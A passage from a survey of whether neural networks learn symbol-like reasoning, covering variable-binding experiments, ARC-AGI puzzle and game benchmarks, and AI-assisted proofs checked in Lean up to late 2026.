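In an extended version of the study, Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families for the same mechanisms, and added analogies between strings of letters and between words. They found good evidence in three families but equivocal results in GPT-2, the oldest. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three steps in three model families and found them operating before the models had seen enough examples to be accurate. Copying in activity from runs with more examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% with no examples in the prompt, and from 17%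 to 88% with one. The examples in a prompt therefore seem to amplify a mechanism that training has already produced.

### Varied data as the cause

Transformers might learn such mechanisms because attention, which is built into their design, is well suited to comparing and retrieving words. Li and Webb tested this by training networks from scratch, mostly transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each problem had one complete ABA or ABB example followed by two new words.

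The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads like Llama's but applied the rule differently. They stored the two words of the incomplete example in separate parts of a vector, then rotated the vector or left it unchanged, depending on the rule, so that the right word ended up in the part that determines the output.

To measure how much a network relied on roles, Li and Webb averaged its activity at the last word of the example, separately over many ABA problems and many ABB problems. They then took a new ABA problem, subtracted the ABA average at that position and added the ABB average, without changing the words. If the network represents the rule separately from the words, it should now give the ABB answer. The *flip rate* is the share of problems on which the answer changes from ABA to ABB, or from ABB to ABA when the swap is reversed.

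Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways. Each row of this table is a separate experiment:

| What varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Words tied to one role | All | near 0% | None | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | about 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

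Networks trained on only 200 examples failed to learn the task, so their low flip rate is expected. The experiment with words tied to roles is more informative, because every network solved nearly all new problems of the familiar kind. The flip rate fell to almost zero when networks could always succeed by learning which words went with which role.

The comparison between 2 and 10 rules also changed the length of the patterns. The two rules were the three-word patterns ABA and ABB, while the ten were five-word patterns such as ABCBA. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from the longer patterns rather than the larger number of rules.

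Li and Webb then tested the networks with the roles reversed. With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks whose training had tied every word to a role failed. With a much larger vocabulary they passed, even though no word in the test had played that role before. A likely reason is that thousands of words cover most of the space of possible vectors, so a network that can copy all of them will also copy a familiar word from an unfamiliar position. Learning thousands of separate facts about words may also be harder than learning the rule.

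Attention was not necessary. Li and Webb altered the transformer in three ways, each removing a feature that seemed useful for handling symbols, and flip rates stayed at 90% or above. They also trained plain multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of ordinary neurons without attention. These reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, but took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. They closely resemble the networks that Marcus trained to copy even numbers, so the result supports the view that the main problem for Marcus's networks was the digit that never varied in training.

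The same pattern appeared in a task that requires binding a name to a description. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network should answer "tall". The flip rate was 100% when words could be either names or descriptions, but 44% when each word was always one or the other. Again, a multilayer perceptron did as well as a transformer.

Larger networks did not reach the symbolic solution sooner. With a vocabulary of 50 words, a transformer with 86 million weights learned the task quickly, but its flip rate was still 0% at that point and rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A transformer with half a million weights learned more slowly, but its flip rate was 96% as soon as it had learned the task. The larger network apparently had enough capacity to learn a statistical shortcut that the smaller one couldn't.

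These results are the best evidence so far that varied data can produce symbol-like mechanisms without help from the architecture. But the flip rate measures something quite simple. With two rules, a network needs only a switch that selects which of two words to copy, which doesn't require anything like a general system of variables. The study also doesn't prove that the mechanism caused the success on reversed roles, since varied data might have produced both.

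### Words that never appeared in training

In Li and Webb's tests, every word had appeared somewhere in training. A rule that depends only on form should also work for symbols that were absent from training. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To See the Unseen* on propositional logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" Some problems had up to 20 statements and 40 rules. They trained small transformers to write out each deduction before answering, and kept 100 tokens out of training to use as new symbols.

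The transformers did well with familiar symbols but failed when even the symbol in the question was new. One reason is that the model had learned never to write the new tokens, so it skipped them in its reasoning or wrote a familiar symbol instead. Lazić and colleagues added *copy attention*, a direct route from the words in the input to the output. With this and 9,600 different symbols in training, the model could handle one new symbol, but it still failed when every symbol was new.

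The remaining problem was that the vectors for the new symbols had become almost identical. A transformer stores a vector for each token, and these models use the same vector to read and write the token. The vectors start out random and therefore distinct. Lazić and colleagues proved that under gradient descent with weight decay, each training step multiplies the distance between the vectors of two unused tokens by at most 1 − η(λ − r²p). Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of the weight decay, r is the largest possible length of the vector the network compares with the token vectors, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token. As the model learns that these tokens never occur, p falls towards zero and the distance shrinks. The proof doesn't cover the optimiser that most developers use, but in experiments with that optimiser the vectors also became almost identical,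 even without weight decay.

A model can't apply "if U1 then U2" if it can hardly tell U1 from U2. When Lazić and colleagues froze the symbols' vectors at their random starting values, all the models could reason with new symbols, although those with copy attention were more accurate. Resetting the vectors every 100 steps also worked if the training symbols were varied enough or the model had copy attention. The models had evidently learned a rule that could apply to new symbols, and their failures came from how they represented the symbols. Freezing the vectors resembles Newell and Simon's list processing, in which a symbol is an arbitrary address, because a frozen random vector is also arbitrary and serves only to distinguish one symbol from another.

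The collapse also occurs in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest model, the average similarity between these tokens was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary ones. In the largest, it was 0.24, compared with 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model further on logic problems, it reached 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols, but took about 5,000 steps with the reserved tokens. The collapse matters less in everyday use, because a language model receives an invented word such as "blick" as a string of familiar pieces.

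Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, solve the problem by design. Their transformer processes a formula in parallel streams, one for each variable. Each stream marks its own variable as "this one" and all the rest as "another", and the model then combines the results. Renaming the variables only changes the order of the streams, so Işık and Li could prove that the model gives the same answer with the names changed to match. The model also did better than GPT-5.2, a much larger general model, at finding sequences of events that satisfy formulas about time.

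This is an advantage of built-in symbols, since no amount of varied data gives such a guarantee. But the guarantee covers only consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. The designers also have to specify which tokens are interchangeable. That is easy in logic, where variables are marked, but much harder in ordinary language, where a name can carry information.

### Whether these mechanisms are symbols

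Yang and colleagues argue that Llama's mechanism has two defining properties of symbol processing. It represents a role the same way whatever word fills it, and it uses the role to find a word stored elsewhere. They see this as partly vindicating both sides, because a network can learn to reason abstractly without built-in symbols, but does so by developing its own.

The retrieval heads use a role to fetch an arbitrary word, which is variable binding by any ordinary definition. The network learned to do this without a designer choosing the binding operation, whereas Smolensky had to choose one himself. A sceptic could still explain the symbol abstraction heads without variables, by arguing that they only detect repeated words. Connectionists made the same argument about the infants who could tell ABA sound patterns from ABB.

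The more serious doubt is how abstract the roles are. Yang and colleagues found that their symbol abstraction and induction heads still carried some information about the particular words. They suggest this might explain why language models, like people, reason better when the content is believable. The finding fits well with McCoy and colleagues' limitivist position, that networks approach symbol systems without quite reaching them. Fodor and Pylyshyn would also want to see rules that apply to phrases inside other phrases, but the ABA pattern has no nested phrases.

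Generalising from one mechanism to the rest of a model is also risky. Llama models use roles to complete patterns but use remainders and ranges to add numbers, and Li and Webb's transformers applied the ABA rule by a different method from Llama's. Lindsey and colleagues say their technique gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among those successes. Nobody has yet traced a long legal argument or an original proof through a frontier model in this way.

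Networks can learn mechanisms that work much like symbols for simple rules over arbitrary words, and they don't need a special architecture to do so. It is less clear whether networks need such mechanisms to generalise. Yang and colleagues' ablations show that Llama needs certain attention heads for this task, but they don't show that every network would need something similar. The network that learned to add modulo 113 got nearly every unfamiliar pair right by adding angles instead.

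## 2019 to 2026: learning the rules of unfamiliar puzzles and games

A network that completes "blick dax" with "blick" has applied a rule to new words, but it may have practised that rule thousands of times in training. Working out an unfamiliar rule is harder. In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now known as ARC-AGI-1), a set of 1,000 puzzles that test this ability. Each puzzle has its own rule, so knowing the rule of one doesn't solve another.

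Chollet regarded skill at any particular task as poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can improve a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge and experience it starts with. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles rely only on ideas that psychologists think people have from early childhood, such as objects, goals, counting and basic geometry. Language and school knowledge are not supposed to help.

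### One puzzle and two ways to solve it

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the starting grids contain red line segments, and the finished grids add a symmetrical cyan diamond around each line. With only two examples, the solver has very little evidence about what determines the size of a diamond. It gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

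One approach is to search for a program that turns each starting grid into its finished grid. For the diamonds, the program might find each red line, measure it, and colour the cells on either side, with fewer cells towards the ends. The system runs each candidate program on the examples and discards it if any cell is wrong. A wrong program can still pass. For example, if the lines in the examples were equally long, a program that always draws diamonds of the same size would pass.

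The other approach is to have a network predict the finished grid directly, without writing down a rule. Many such systems use *test-time training*, which adjusts the network's weights on the puzzle's own examples before it answers.

Two systems solved most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by having a language model write candidate solutions, test them and revise the best ones, one in Python and the other in English. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on program search, reports scores of 79.6% for J. Berman's system and 77.1% for E. Pang's. Pang's system wrote Python and kept a library of useful functions for later puzzles. Berman's wrote its programs in English, so a language model had to carry them out, according to ARC Prize's review of that year's contest (2025).

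Among the direct predictors, the best open-source entry of 2024 scored 53.5% with test-time training. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 weights, solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, although it started from random weights and trained only on the puzzle it was solving.

Reasoning models fall between the two approaches, because they can describe and test rules in their chain of thought but then write the answer grid themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Part of the public puzzle set was in o3's training data, but the test puzzles were not public. A system could therefore find new rules in this format without writing an executable program.

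### The drop from the first version to the second

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but made the rules more complicated. Many puzzles combine several steps or have a rule that changes with the context. Vahdati and colleagues surveyed 82 approaches and found that program search, hybrid systems and neural networks all scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They conclude that all share a fundamental limitation in compositional generalisation.

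The table shows some of the scores. They come from several different test sets, so small differences mean little.

| System | How it works | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman | Language model revises rules in English | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| Pang | Language model revises Python programs | 77.1% | 26.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Small network repeatedly improves its answer | 45% | 8% |
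| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose language model | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | General-purpose reasoning model | over 96% | 84.6% |

Every system did worse on the second version, including those that wrote explicit programs. But the drops were less uniform than the survey's summary suggests. The Tiny Recursive Model's score fell by more than four-fifths, while Gemini's fell by about an eighth.

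People also found the second version harder. The average person solved 77% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in one study and 60% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in another. Rules with more steps give a solver more chances to make a mistake, so a lower score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't by itself show that a system can't combine steps.

Systems soon passed the supposed limit. NVARC won the 2025 contest, in which systems run offline on modest hardware, with 24.03% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% a year later and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes another leading system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In this system, several copies of an open language model write and test programs separately, and a further stage inspects their solutions and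 revises the answers. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single component.

Some of the progress may come from familiarity with ARC. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. The hidden puzzles were new but resembled the public ones, and ARC Prize could not tell how much the earlier exposure helped.

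### AlexNot, a solver without a neural network

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a purely symbolic solver called AlexNot to see how far it could get without a neural network. It looks for the shortest program that describes a puzzle's examples. "Draw a diamond around every red line" is much shorter than a list of every cyan cell, and it also applies to lines that aren't in the examples. AlexNot searches by varying its best programs and keeping the improvements, guided by hand-written pattern detectors.

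AlexNot, a symbolic system, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, roughly half of NVARC's score. It needed 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035, less than a five-thousandth of NVARC's cost of about $0.20. The comparison slightly favours AlexNot, because its designers could study the public puzzles it was scored on, while NVARC was scored on hidden ones. A combination of the two systems scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

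This is evidence that symbols can make learning efficient, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. The designers also supplied the pattern detectors, so some of the efficiency comes from their knowledge of what such puzzles contain. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 hand-made games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting. Later levels can add new rules. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a list of permitted actions.

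The score depends on how many actions the player uses. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level with no more actions than the baseline. People who give up or use more actions than the baseline also fall short of 100%, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

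In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on hidden games and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by the two models at the public games and found three common failures.

The most common mistake was to learn what an action did without working out how to use it to complete the game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture shown in the corner. Opus had identified the action that turned the container by its fourth move and the one that applied paint by its sixth. It never inferred that it should turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored zero.

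The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a falling-sand simulation, or as Flood-It, a game about filling areas with colour, and wasted moves testing ideas from those games.

Finally, a model could complete a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking the targets.

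These were failures to find the rule, unlike the wrong moves in long Tower of Hanoi solutions. Voting among several attempts would not have helped much.

### What the model could remember

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes some of the failures to the standard harness, which deleted a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves as well.

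OpenAI changed two settings for its newer model GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the reasoning and summarising long records instead of cutting them. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

This makes the earlier diagnosis less certain, because a player who never connects turning the container with dipping it may be unable to form the rule, or may have formed it and then lost it. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder, accepted that general-purpose settings open to all of a company's customers are fair if testers report the settings and the cost.

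### Whether the rules need to be a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write the rules of each game as code, using a harness called Schema that they describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. For cd82, such a program would record which way the container faces and predict where the paint will land, so the model could test a sequence of moves without using up any in the real game.

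The scores were very high, but Schema changed many things at once. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tried to separate the ingredients by comparing four versions of one agent:

1. The agent keeps a description of the game in words.
2. It must also keep a program that simulates the game.
3. The harness also prompts it from time to time to replace special cases in the program with more general rules.
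4. It must also replay its past moves in the program and make every predicted screen match the recorded one exactly.

Rodionov ran each version with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort, once on each of the 25 public games. Using a better model or more effort often affected scores more than the choice of version did. With GPT-5.5, adding only the requirement to keep a program led to lower scores than using a description alone. The version with exact checking scored highest in every condition, though sometimes narrowly, and used far more resources.

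The table adds Rodionov's later runs with GPT-5.6 Sol to the other results for that model on the public games.

| What the model could do | Result |
|---|---|
| See its past moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| Keep its reasoning, with long records summarised | 38.3% |
| Write the rules as a program and plan with it (Schema) | 95.4% |
| Check its program exactly against every recorded screen | About 99% |
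| Keep a description in words and run code when it chose to | Completed every level, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline |

In the last and most informative result, the model completed every level efficiently at the highest effort without keeping and checking a program. With a checked program, it used even fewer actions, and it also completed every level at a lower effort. Checked programs therefore made the agent more reliable but were not strictly necessary.

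All of Rodionov's agents wrote notes and could run Python, so the study doesn't show how well a model would do without external symbols. OpenAI's 38.3% result is closer to such a test because that model couldn't run code, but its retained reasoning was largely written in words. The public games also came out before GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training data may have included them. Zeng and colleagues gained a further advantage by rerunning low-scoring games with more effort and keeping the better score.

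### GPT-6 Astra's notes and programs

The best evidence comes from games the public has not seen. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's results on these games. Its best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. Its best score rose to 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long records.

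With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including "none". With notes alone, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. This suggests that Astra's main difficulty in the standard harness was keeping track of what it had worked out. But the harness doesn't explain the whole advance since the spring, because scores in the standard harness had already risen from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

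Astra also learned quickly. With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a successful AI would need to explore much more than a person.

By Chollet's own definition, though, actions are only part of what a model uses to learn a game. Astra was trained on far more text and code than anyone reads in a lifetime. The action count excludes that training and measures how efficiently a model learns a game afterwards.

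Astra's notes in the standard harness used a compact notation that it made up as it played. In the game s5i5, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, which Astra named by their colour numbers:

- `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` is a plan. It lengthens mechanism 8 to three units, pulls mechanism 10 back to two, and then shortens mechanism 8 to one.
- `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` records where on the screen to find the controls. Astra could then write "9−" in a plan without repeating the position.

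In another game, wa30, the note `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` meant that on turn 5 the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

These notes are symbolic structure in the full sense. The name "9−" does not resemble the control at (39,4), and Astra could change the value of P on every turn while its rules for using P stayed the same, which is variable binding done in writing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and information-dense.

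In a separate setup called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code. The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra began with a program to navigate the maze, added another for combat when it met the guards, and wrote a third to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what appeared on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs measure the model and its software together.

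Scores still differed between harnesses at the end of the year. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard harness with 81.2%. Frieder's agents also scored well on a much smaller budget, reaching 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts, and Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

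### Vindication for symbols or for learning

Marcus responded to Astra within days in a post called "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra". He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often facing hostility. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now built and manipulated such models. The quotation comes from gleem in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, which reproduces most of the post.

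Marcus also called the judgement very tentative. Marcus thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and outsiders know little about how the system works. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where answers can be verified.

People who favour learning over built-in symbolic reasoning can also cite this result as support. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody built variables or a logic engine into Astra or gave it a language for describing these games. It invented the notation because it was useful. On this reading, the hand-built part of the older symbolic programme was unnecessary, much as Sutton would have predicted.

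The two readings are compatible because they use "required" in different senses. Astra is strong evidence against the need for built-in symbols. It also supports Marcus's view that explicit models of how things work are valuable, since a very capable learner chose to write them. It would be too strong to say that Astra did this unaided, because it learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics and code, which cont
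ains many examples of people inventing names for things and writing rules about them.

It's less clear that the symbols explain the best scores. Astra's visible notes come from the harness in which it scored 62.7%. When it scored 99.9%, it relied on preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not see. That reasoning may well have contained the same kind of notation, or better, but only OpenAI could check. No one outside OpenAI has shown whether Astra's network binds variables internally when it plays, as researchers have for simple patterns in Llama.

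The games are also close to an ideal case for explicit rules. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite goal. Seeing the container rotate once when a player turns it may be enough to establish the rule. A program can then reproduce the whole history exactly, and a single wrong cell proves that something is missing. In a world with chance events or faulty sensors, even the correct rules would often fail this check, so a system would have to judge which mismatches to ignore.

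## 2024 to 2026: proof checkers and the solution of open mathematical problems

A mathematical proof covers every case, including those nobody has looked at, whereas a program that matches every recorded screen of a game may still be wrong about the next one. A proof assistant such as Lean can check each step of a proof. If AI systems need formal reasoning anywhere, they should need it in mathematics, where it can help in searching for a proof, training the model that searches, or checking the result. Between 2024 and 2026, AI went from school competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis, and much of the search for proofs shifted from formal languages to ordinary prose.

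### A proof in two lines

This Lean proof shows that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. P and Q can be any propositions, and h is the assumption that both are true. The second line is the proof, which takes the right half of h and then the left half. If the halves were in the other order, Lean would reject the proof, because it would establish "P and Q" instead.

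A small program called the kernel checks each Lean proof. If it accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, whether the proof came from a person, a language model or a random search.

The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a careless author might write that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This statement is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

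People would soon notice that mistake, because Lean would never accept a proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if the statement also required a to be less than 0, no natural number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of something that looks like Fermat's theorem.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem.

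The kernel can also have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. Lean therefore now comes with several independent checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and proved that it is consistent if set theory is. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

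### Searching in a formal language

In January 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a hybrid of a language model and a symbolic deduction engine. The engine uses the rules of geometry to derive everything it can from a diagram. If this doesn't produce a proof, the language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the engine tries again.

To prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, AlphaGeometry's language model might add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the symbolic engine can derive that they are congruent and that the angles at B and C are equal. The model learned which points to add from about 100 million artificial examples, which DeepMind made by running the engine on random diagrams. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier system.

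AlphaProof, announced that July, used Lean for other kinds of problems. A network was given what remained to be proved and generated the next line. Lean either rejected the line or returned whatever still needed proof, and the system searched the resulting tree of possibilities. Reinforcement learning then made the network more likely to repeat choices that had led to complete proofs.

DeepMind got most of its practice problems by having a language model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into Lean. Mistranslations did little harm, because a wrong translation is still a definite statement that the system can practise proving or disproving.

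At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they finished one point short of a gold medal, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* notes. People had translated the problems into formal language for the systems. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

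### Olympiad gold in ordinary prose

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Their reasoning models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limit, without using Lean, and people graded the proofs. The models relied on long chains of thought, and Google's also explored several lines of reasoning in parallel.

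Harmonic, a start-up that relies on Lean, also reached gold that year, according to the Simons Foundation. So formal search still worked, but a model could do as well without it, at least on problems with solutions a few pages long.

It is harder to rule out that formal checking helped during training. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. If a problem has a numerical answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the right one, but this also rewards bad arguments that happen to reach the right number. Lean checks the whole argument. It can also check proofs of theorems that nobody has proved before, so a system can keep training after it has surpassed the people whose work it learned from.

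Outsiders don't know how much the developers of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 used Lean-checked proofs in training. A model that reasons in prose may have learned to reason more carefully partly from such proofs.

### More zeros on the line

The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its zeros (the points where it equals 0) lie on a single vertical line in the plane of complex numbers, except for well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the other zeros lie on this line. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%, and Anthropic published an account of how.

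A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, copies of the model that worked on parts of the task. He mostly contributed messages such as "keep going". The subagents wrote hundreds of Python scripts, reviewed one another's proofs and compared their conjectures with known zeros thousands of times. Such numerical tests can refute a conjecture but can't prove one.

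In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros. These assumed the hypothesis was true, but other mathematicians later removed that assumption. For the new proof, Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Roughly speaking, it built a mathematical space in which zeros on the line give positive directions and zeros off the line give negative ones, then applied an inequality to the whole space at once.

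Anthropic also published one subagent's working record, which shows it thinking in text files of notes and draft proofs. The record omits the model's private reasoning. Claude later wrote a Lean version with another member of staff while two of the company's mathematicians studied the argument. In this case the search was informal, though it made heavy use of external symbols, and Lean provided the final check.

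Mathematicians had already known a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s when, in August 2026, a team of Claude agents spent eleven days writing one in Lean. Anthropic reports that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work on them and proved them. The proof was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to compile it.

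### Fluids that blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow must stay smooth for ever or can "blow up" in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution, a proof that blow-up can happen (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*).

Hours earlier, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released proofs of blow-up for several related equations. They too had used AI heavily, and had built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that this approach adds small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow. The flow amplifies these ripples until they dominate, and then the process repeats with finer ripples.

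Alpöge and Buckmaster obtained their main results on 15 August and finished checking them in Lean a week later. They then spent weeks rewriting a barely readable AI-written proof so that people could follow it. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that they held back another result because Lean had not finished checking it. Fortnow observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they write it up properly.

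OpenAI released a paper along with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the arguments in the paper and the code differ. At one point the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 because it sums a different series. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

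The Lean code still establishes the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But readers who want to reuse a step from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that translations of ordinary papers will often go wrong.

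It is less clear how OpenAI's system found the proof. The wording of OpenAI's release suggests that the written argument came first. The European Mathematical Society (2026) objected that the internal model was not generally accessible. Without it, outsiders could check the Lean code but not repeat the search.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced another 377 results. The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that every zero of the zeta function is at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where zeros could lie. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis follow from this weaker one.

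Most of the 377 results came from a single prompt, according to a report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Fewer than half of the 722 papers in the release came with any Lean code. It would therefore be hard to argue that models need to work inside a proof assistant to produce new mathematics.

Even where there was Lean code, it didn't always prove the main result. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems doesn't state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than this.

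### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The proof is written entirely in Lean and is about 17 million lines long.

The main ideas came from informal mathematics. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarises a note that Alpöge published with the code. The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov used polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating them with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Alpöge had steered the work towards a suitable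 analogy, and Claude then went well beyond what he could follow in detail.

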